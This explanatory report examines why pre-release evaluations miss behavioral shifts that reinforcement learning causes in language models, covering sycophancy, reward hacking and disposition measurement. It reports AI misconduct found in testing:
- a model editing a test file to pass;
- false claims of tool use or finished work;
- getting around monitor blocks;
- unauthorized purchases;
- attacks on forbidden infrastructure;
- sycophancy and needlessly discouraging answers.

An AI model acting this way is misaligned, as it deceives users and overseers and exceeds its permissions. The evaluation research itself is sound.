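# Why pre-deployment evaluations miss behavioral shifts from reinforcement learning

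## How reinforcement learning changes behavior and what is checked before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer runs on an AI model before deciding whether to release it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through many such tests, including exams in mathematics and coding, attempts to draw out dangerous instructions, and trial conversations with staff. On several occasions, a new version passed its tests but, after release, behaved differently from the old one in ways its developer had not intended. Reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training that rewards some answers over others, probably caused some of these changes, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

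Three cases have useful public documentation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them even when this was untrue or against their interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, which was released in November 2025. The model used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models also increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit the company later explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

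### How the training works

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, the model writes its own answers and the developer's system scores them, so nobody has to supply example answers.

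In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, such as a request for feedback on a business plan. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. One or more reward signals then score each answer. A reward signal can be a program that tests the model's code, a grader model trained on people's comparisons of answers, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The developer gives each signal a weight, and the system adds the weighted scores into one number. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones slightly more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones slightly less likely. Training repeats these rounds many times with new prompts.

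The update responds only to the total score. OpenAI wants the score to reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things, and notes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behavior at the end of training. But answers have many other features, such as length, tone and choice of metaphors, and any feature that happens to accompany higher scores also becomes more common.

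In an example with invented numbers, a model opens 2% of its answers before RL by praising the user's question, which nobody asked it to do. A quality grader scores these answers 0.1 points lower than otherwise similar ones because the praise adds nothing, while a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.9 points higher. With weights of 0.9 for the grader and 0.1 for the user ratings, the effects cancel (−0.09 + 0.09 = 0), so training doesn't change how often the model praises questions. If the developer then changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, perhaps for good reasons unrelated to praise, a praising answer scores −0.06 + 0.36 = 0.30 points higher than a plain one.

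How far a gap of 0.3 points moves the model depends on how hard the training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard idealization, in which training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose that praise adds 0.3 points to any answer and is otherwise unrelated to the score. The rest of the reward then cancels out in the ratio of praising to plain answers, so training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.3β). If 2% of answers contain praise before training, the share rises to about 8% with β = 5, 29% with β = 10, and 89% with β = 20. A person comparing two answers might hardly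 notice a difference of 0.3 points, but training rewards it on every prompt.

The formula also implies that a feature the starting model never produces cannot grow, because any multiple of zero is zero. Shapira and colleagues point out a related limit for sycophancy, which is that a model almost certain of its own answer, whatever the user believes, can shift only slightly. They add that the gap in average scores reliably predicts shifts only when the pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh an average that points the other way. Real training also only approximates the ideal solution.

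Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward signals contain such gaps. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief on the user's part, and generated 64 answers to each that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, the kind of grader that learns from human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, which applies optimization pressure without any training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on prompts where corrections had. A version of the model that had gone through RL was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version.

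The selection experiment is the more persuasive of these results because the researchers could predict from the reward gap which way responses to each group of prompts would shift. The comparison with the RL-trained version uses only one pair of models. These results all concern public reward models, and a large developer's private reward signals may have smaller gaps or gaps in other places.

In this report, a capability is what a model can do at its best on a task, and a disposition is what it tends to do when several behaviors are open to it. A behavioral shift is a change in dispositions between two versions of a model, whether or not its capabilities changed. A side effect is a behavioral shift that the developer did not aim for, like the praise in the example.

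RL can produce the wrong disposition in a model while leaving its capabilities intact. The review *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a video-game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always on the right side of the screen during training. The agent learned to move right, and when the coin was on the left, it still moved right and missed the coin, although it had the skills to reach it. The review also covers reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one example, a model edited a test file so that its code would pass the tests.

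### The checks before a launch

OpenAI described its release process in the May 2025 post on GPT-4o. It ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. Experienced designers of model behavior also spent significant time talking to each candidate. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks" and used them to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss.

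Safety evaluations checked whether the model met a minimum standard. Most concerned direct harm by a malicious user, while others covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. If a candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

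Of these checks, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop the launch directly. It had begun to test for deception and for hallucination (stating made-up things as fact), but it used those results more to follow overall progress than to hold back a release. It used the offline scores, the testers' impressions and the A/B results to judge whether to go ahead. There was therefore a formal barrier to releasing a model that had become more willing to help with a crime, but not one that had become more flattering, since flattery involves no malicious user and no deployment test tracked it.

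Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on a mix of checks similar to OpenAI's. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers, and a first release to a small group.

The list of pre-release checks has grown since then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document that accompanied that 2026 model, includes tests for deceptive behavior on prompts representative of real use. One of them targets the calculator habit. OpenAI treated these tests primarily as a check for regressions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further check, in which the unreleased model writes new replies to recent real conversations. The post describes the industry's usual tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts, and real prompts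 that evaluators picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial.

### Attributing a shift to reinforcement learning

Users who complain after a release that the assistant has changed are judging the whole product, and the trained model is only one part of it. The developer also writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation, and uses serving software to run the model and select each word of the output. Any of these can change with a release or between releases, and so can the training data and the requests that users send. The GPT-4o update alone combined changes to the handling of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data.

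Two incidents at Anthropic show that a model's behavior can change without any training. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, to make the model less wordy. It withdrew the instruction four days later because, combined with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse. In August 2025 Claude models occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, which Anthropic later traced to a faulty server configuration.

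Both faults got past internal testing. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that weeks of tests on the new instruction had shown no regression, but broader tests during the later investigation found a 3% drop in quality. The fact that evaluations missed a change is therefore not enough to show that RL caused it. The corruption from the server fault did not appear when Claude ran on other companies' platforms. Such differences are worth looking for in other cases, because a shift that comes from training should appear wherever the model runs.

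Comparing misbehavior counts before and after a release provides limited evidence about the effects of training. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of a range of misbehaviors in ChatGPT and compared how much each rate changed while one model was in service with how much it changed from one model to the next. In the median case, the rate varied more during a model's time in service than between successive models. The researchers caution that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during that time complicate the comparison, and these same adjustments make it hard to attribute a change to training. Among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile, the differences between models were greater. A fivefold jump at a release therefore deserves more attention than a rise of a third, but it shows only that something about the release was different.

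The best evidence that a reward signal caused a behavioral shift comes from a controlled training experiment. The researcher trains a model twice from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, once with the suspect signal and once without it, then tests both versions with the same system prompt and serving system. If the shift appears only with the signal, and repeated runs give the same result, the signal caused it. A simpler experiment compares a model just before and just after its RL stage, which can tie a shift to RL as a whole but not to a specific signal. Researchers outside the large companies mostly run these experiments on public models, so they learn that a kind of signal can produce a kind of shift, but not whether it did so in a particular product.

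An audit of a reward signal provides the next strongest evidence. The auditor collects answers from training, pairs those that show the behavior with answers to the same task that do not, and compares their scores. When OpenAI did this for the goblins, it found that one signal, meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select, gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Such an audit establishes that an incentive existed, but not that the incentive affected the model's behavior, because another signal may have cancelled it, as the grader did at first in the example of the praise. OpenAI partly addressed this limitation by tracking the creature words during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

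Comparisons between releases are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, for the reasons above, but they take the least effort and are usually available first. A developer can improve them considerably by running the old and new models on identical prompts with the same system prompt, which removes differences in instructions and in what users asked. The two models may still differ in pre-training, fine-tuning data and rewards all at once.

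By this standard, the evidence that RL caused the behavior is strongest for the goblins, where OpenAI has both the audit and the training record. Even there, the training stages are hard to separate, because developers reuse a model's own answers as fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. For GPT-4o, OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed and considered the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal a likely contributor. But it called this an early assessment, the signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's post doesn't describe retraining the model without it. The evidence is weakest for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking and date its appearance to GPT-5.1, but they present no training experiment and no audit of the rewards behind it.

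## Deciding what to measure: abilities or tendencies

A capability test measures how often a model succeeds at a task when it tries, such as solving an equation or finding a bug. A disposition test records which action the model takes when it is capable of several. The video-game agent that missed its coin had the skill to reach it. Similarly, a language model's dispositions can change while its capability scores stay flat.

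### How a score stays flat

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 6 and it answers 102, both before and after more RL. Its arithmetic score doesn't change. Now suppose the user says they got 112 and asks whether that is right. The old version corrects the mistake, but the new version agrees with it. The new version can still multiply, but a test made up of plain arithmetic questions can't reveal the change because those questions don't include a user's answer for the model to agree with.

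RL can produce this change if agreement earns a higher reward whenever a user has stated a view, because correct answers to plain sums still earn the same reward as before. An evaluator can separate the two explanations for a wrong answer by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with the user stating a wrong answer. A model that fails both versions probably can't do the sum, while one that fails only when the user is wrong has the ability but doesn't use it.

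A capability score can also hide a disposition that does affect the answers. Suppose a 100-question exam gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for "I don't know". A cautious model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 40. A bolder one gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines 20. Both score 40, but the bolder model gives twice as many wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a real case. On factual questions that it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the change in its net accuracy was within the margin of error.

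Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about a model, not a direct reading of its ability. Most benchmarks score a model by its share of correct answers, which treats every question as equally informative and every deviation as random noise. But a model's answers also shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the context, including the system prompt. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say what a score is supposed to measure before they interpret it. In the exam above, evaluators would have to decide whether the score measures knowledge alone or knowledge mixed with a willingness to guess.

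### Success inside a band

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capabilities and dispositions (which they call propensities) into mathematical form. They start from item response theory, a branch of statistics that many standardized exams use. Its usual formula for a capability question is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty and keeps rising as ability increases, so a more able model is never less likely to succeed.

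Dispositions don't work this way, because a model can have too much of one or too little. An assistant that agrees with every user fails the users who are wrong, and one that contradicts everybody fails the users who are right. The researchers therefore give each question a band of acceptable dispositions:

P = A·σ(a(θ − b_l))·σ(a(b_u − θ))

In this formula θ is the model's position on a disposition scale, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the band. The term with b_l is close to 1 when θ is well above b_l, and the term with b_u is close to 1 when θ is well below b_u, so their product is high only when θ is well inside the band. The slope a now sets how steeply success falls at the edges, and A is a scaling factor. If too much of the trait is never harmful, b_u goes to infinity, its term becomes 1, and with A = 1 the formula reduces to the capability formula.

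The width of the band depends on the question. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a model that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong liking does when it holds $200. An unbiased model should succeed on both questions, but the product of the two terms is always below 1, especially when the band is narrow. To correct this, the researchers replace a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and set A = 1/σ(a′r)². The probability of success is then exactly 1 in the middle of every band and roughly 0.5 at the ends.

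On an invented scale of agreeableness, −3 is a model that contradicts everyone and +3 is one that agrees with everything. One question has a band from −2 to 1 and a base slope of 1, so r = 1.5, a′ ≈ 1.95 and A ≈ 1.11. For a model at θ = 0, the probability of success is 1.11 × σ(3.90) × σ(1.95), or about 95%. If training moves the model to θ = 2, the probability becomes 1.11 × σ(7.79) × σ(−1.95), or about 14%. The calculation doesn't include arithmetic ability, so the model's success rate on a sum it solved 95% of the time can stay at 95%.

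The table adds a more lenient question, with a band from −3 to 3.

| Model's position θ | Strict question (−2 to 1) | Lenient question (−3 to 3) | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 55% | 97% | 95% |
| 2 | 14% | 83% | 95% |

A move from 0 to 1 lowers the model's score by 40 percentage points on the strict question but by only 3 on the lenient one. If a suite contains only questions that nobody but an extreme flatterer would fail, a model can become clearly more flattering while its score barely drops. Questions with little room for error, such as those in which the user's plan is decent but has one real flaw, reveal the change early.

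### Measuring dispositions in practice

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the band model on four dispositions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each disposition, they prepared about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. Each question had three options. Two appealed to models biased in opposite directions, and a strongly biased model shouldn't pick the third. GPT-4.1 rated each question's band using a written rubric.

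The researchers then ran twelve models: ten from six families such as Llama and Qwen, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They used system prompts to push each model to seven levels of each disposition, from −3 to +3, and added a run without such a prompt. They then calculated the value of θ that made each set of right and wrong answers most probable.

The correlation between the level specified in the prompt and the measured level was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. Most of the exceptions involved introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. The models also differed when the prompt did not specify a level. On risk aversion, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is strongly risk-seeking, while one small DeepSeek model scored 1.10.

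So the method can usually recover a shift when the researchers know its direction and rough size in advance. These experiments did not test whether it can detect an unexpected shift after RL, which is harder. An instruction to take risks probably also changes a model's answers more uniformly than a reward that favors risk only in some conversations.

In further experiments, the researchers tried to predict which questions a model would get right. One predictor used ratings of 18 abilities that each question calls for, and another also used ratings of the dispositions involved. The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency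 to answer beyond one's knowledge, raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, none designed around a disposition, including LSAT and SAT questions. On benchmarks the predictor had not trained on, adding dispositions raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for ten of the twelve models. When the predictor had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These gains are small. The researchers expect dispositions to matter more in long tasks and social settings but have not tested this.

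Their criticism of existing disposition tests may be of more immediate use to an evaluator. They list five faults:

- Many tests reduce a trait to one average, which depends on the mix of situations. If half the questions catch too much agreement and half catch too little, a model can swing from one fault to the other and keep its score.
- Many ask what the model would do in some situation instead of putting it there.
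- Many confuse disposition with ability or with refusal training. A model may accept a false claim simply because it doesn't know better.
- The tests lack a common scale that evaluators could apply to any task, including tasks where the trait makes no difference.
- They have no formal notion of a right amount.

A developer trying to reduce a trait can overcorrect. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had markedly improved on the previous version, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, which, judging by the name, err in the opposite direction. A test that counts only flattery would score a needlessly discouraging model as a success.

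*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, extends the method from four dispositions to 28. It includes rubrics and 8,376 questions on traits such as risk aversion, need for power, narcissism and conformity. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each meant to separate two neighboring levels of a trait in a high-risk setting such as financial advice or cybersecurity. GPT-5.1 then rated each question's band of trait levels without seeing the intended band. Its rating matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

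A difference of one level can matter a great deal, as the strict question in the table shows. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 also used the same rubrics, so their agreement is evidence that the material is consistent, but not that it measures the intended trait. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they have not yet estimated any AI system's position on the scales. The battery has no scale for sycophancy, although agreeableness, conformity and ultracrepidarianism come close. An evaluator who ran all 28 scales on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would still have had to work out which scores were cause for concern.

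### The dispositions that developers test

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write that AI evaluation has focused primarily on capabilities. This may be fair for the field as a whole, but large developers do test dispositions. OpenAI already had behavior tests in April 2025, and the results generally looked good. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), these covered sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic also investigated sycophancy before releasing Claude Opus 4.5.

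By September 2026, disposition tests filled a large part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many of them. One test checks whether the model tries to get around a block after a second model has stopped an action as unsafe. Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another test, which places a warning or an access restriction in a workplace task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Other tests check whether the model misreports its coding work, admits that its search tool is unavailable, makes purchases without permission, or encourages users to depend on it emotionally. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 covers misleading users, cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusal to cooperate, political even-handedness and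 a range of character traits.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a suite covers the dispositions someone has thought to name. The timing of several tests fits this. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It was already researching emotional reliance at that time, but had not made this work part of the release process. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, emotional reliance had its own tests with simulated users. The test for the calculator habit likewise came after GPT-5.1 had shown the habit in use.

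The clearest recent example is a test OpenAI built after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident involved earlier OpenAI models and difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. For the test, OpenAI used the hardest of these problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra made no such attack.

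OpenAI is also using the incident to build new tests of whether agents contact one another without being asked. In its simulations of how models behave in employees' coding work, it now tracks 11 categories of misaligned behavior, up from 6. Tests built after an incident can stop a known problem from returning in the next model, but they come too late for the release in which the problem first appears.

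### Whether the missing test was a choice

Sycophancy, however, was a known behavior long before April 2025. Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* pointed readers to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a December 2022 paper that came with question sets for measuring it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite another sycophancy study, from 2023. OpenAI also explicitly discouraged the behavior in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

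Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made this point after the update. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. On this view, OpenAI missed the problem in April 2025 because nobody made measuring sycophancy a condition of release, not because pre-deployment evaluation had reached a natural limit. The company had already written down the goal, and other researchers had published ways to measure it.

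The time and effort needed to build a test don't explain the omission either. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a new sycophancy benchmark on April 30, less than a week after the update began to reach users. Two people outside OpenAI had built it in response to the episode. A benchmark built that quickly may be crude, but it can still be enough to compare an old model with a new one.

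Adler's objection is right about sycophancy. He proposed, as quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, that OpenAI have a test for every goal in its Spec. That is a sensible minimum, and an evaluator can check it before a launch by naming a test for each goal in the document. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* goes further and criticizes OpenAI for testing only for particular problems and not for worrying behavior in general. It recommends a large brainstorming session about what else might go wrong soon.

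Adler wondered what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, but a sycophancy test may cover only one form of the trait. The public benchmark Syco-bench has four tests, which measure how far a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, how far its position follows the user's, how much higher it rates an idea when told the idea is the user's, and how readily it plays along with delusional statements. Models differ substantially on each test, but their scores on the four are generally only weakly correlated. A developer that ran only the test about arguments with friends would learn little about how its model responds to delusions.

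Syco-bench offers two explanations for the weak correlations between its tests. Each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or some of the tests may not measure sycophancy very well. Either way, a good score on one test is poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. But the correlations come from comparing different models, while a release evaluation compares two versions of one model. Traits that vary independently across companies' models could still rise together when a developer changes a reward.

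Something like that may have happened in April 2025 with an update that OpenAI said flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Even a narrow test would have had a good chance of detecting some part of a change that broad. The fact that sycophancy takes many forms is a weak excuse for that failure, although it is a good reason not to rely on a single test in the future.

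In the September 2026 system cards, two measures of honesty changed in opposite directions between successive versions of a model. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but more likely to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have reported that honesty had improved.

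The results of tests of GPT-6 Astra's behavior in hacking exercises differ even more. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the forbidden infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave it simulated exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, both tests checked whether Astra would go beyond the limits of a hacking task, and it did so only in the institute's test.

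Adler told Goldman that a developer trying to train sycophancy out of a model may teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. The training would then improve the form of the trait that people check and leave the other forms unchanged, which could explain part of this pattern. A developer can guard against this by measuring each important trait in several different ways, keeping some of those tests out of training, and reporting the results separately. OpenAI did some of this for Astra by building its tests of blocked actions and warnings only after training had finished.

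These measures work for traits that people can name in advance. A careful reader of the Model Spec in early 2025 would have included sycophancy among the traits to test, and might have added false claims about tool use. A test for such claims would catch the calculator habit if it included a calculation. But probably nobody would have added a test for goblins. To find a habit like that before release, an evaluator needs prompts written without a particular trait in mind.

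## Choosing the test prompts: written cases or real conversations

An evaluator can write test prompts by hand, have a model generate them, or take them from real conversations. A written prompt usually reflects somebody's idea of what might go wrong. Real conversations also contain requests that nobody would think of as a test, such as a question about splitting a restaurant bill, and these can reveal model behaviors that nobody has identified. However, developers often pick only the most difficult or harmful conversations, so the test set again reflects what they expect to find.

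### How selected prompts distort an estimate

The rate of misbehavior in actual use is an average over all kinds of conversations, weighted by how common each kind is. A set of difficult prompts gives difficult conversations more weight than they have in actual use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of conversations contain a hostile request that is hard to handle and the rest are ordinary. The old model fails on 20% of the hostile requests and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, or about 20 + 10 = 30 failures per 100,000 conversations. More RL then cuts the failure rate on hostile requests to 10% but raises the rate on ordinary ones to 0.05%, for a total of about 10 + 50 = 60. A test made up only of hostile requests would show misbehavior falling by half even though it had doubled in actual use.

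OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which it uses for system cards and launch decisions, are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 21% of the prompts on harassment, but its rate of harassment in use was 63 per 100,000 turns, more than 300 times lower. OpenAI warns readers about this difference in level. The bigger problem is that the two rates can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 turns in use.

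Selecting prompts by past failures also favors the new model. If an old model and a new one each fail on 1% of all prompts, but not the same ones, then on 100 prompts that the old model got wrong, the old model will score close to zero and the new one will look much better without being better overall. This applies to OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse, and the developers had other models write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expected the older models to refuse less often.

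Difficult sets can also be too easy or too small. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so the set couldn't show a change in either direction. The failure rate in real conversations rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In a small set, a few unusual prompts can cause a false alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the score on hate prompts falling from 0.943 to 0.868, but OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

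Written and difficult prompts remain the better tool for finding rare, severe failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so evaluators have to construct the situation themselves. They also have to write prompts for new product features, since no past conversation includes them. Written prompts allow controlled comparisons too, such as asking for the same sum with and without a user's wrong answer. They can also help improve a model's behavior. OpenAI found that improving a model on tests derived from real incidents also made it safer in use. But the failure rate on a difficult set can't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

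### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, starts from a random sample of conversations instead. For example, to predict how GPT-5.4 will behave while GPT-5.2 is still in service, OpenAI would draw user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, giving each eligible message an equal chance. It would cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If a user had discussed a holiday budget for three messages and then asked for the total in euros, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole discussion, including GPT-5.2's answers, and reply to that last request. The simulation stops after one reply because early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

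An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI doesn't yet track. If the audit finds one, the researchers add it to their list of categories. They then freeze the grader's instructions for every category so that they can't later adjust a definition to suit the result. The grader labels the simulated replies, and the share with a given label is the forecast for that category. If it labels 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000 turns.

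After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rate with the forecast. They also repeat the audit on real traffic to look for anything the first audit missed. This last stage makes the method unusually easy to check, because researchers can test a forecast such as 25 per 100,000 against ordinary use. They can't do this with a score of 0.94 on a difficult test set, since it doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary use.

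Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. They could therefore have missed a shift that appeared mainly when people uploaded documents.

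The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine include lying about tools, stating fabricated facts, and claiming that unfinished work is done. None of the 20 covers sycophancy in general. The closest are "mental health", which covers reinforcing a user's delusions, and "emotional reliance", which covers encouraging unhealthy dependence on the model.

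The audit looked only for new forms of misalignment, so it might well have missed the goblins, which are a harmless quirk of style. But OpenAI points out that the same simulated replies can be used to measure any property of a model. Comparing word frequencies in the old and new models' replies would probably have picked out "goblin" even if nobody had thought to look for it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

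The researchers made forecasts for three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the first two after the fact. Nine of the categories had a matching set of Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 changes for the two methods to predict. In 13 of these, the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

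Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the models had no failures to compare. Excluding those ties, the Challenging Prompts gave the correct result in 7 of 10 cases. The simulation's one miss was disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns although both methods had predicted a fall.

In the remaining 14 cases, where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing. Small changes matter less, and chance can easily reverse them. The simulation rarely gets the direction of a large change wrong, as its 12 out of 13 result shows. But an evaluator doesn't know before the release which changes will be large, so this result doesn't mean that a predicted change is 92% likely to happen.

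The forecasts were usually about the right size too. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds because some categories are a hundred times more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably also correlate strongly with the new ones.

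For that reason, the most useful baseline is a forecast that each rate will stay the same. The table shows rates for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
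| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

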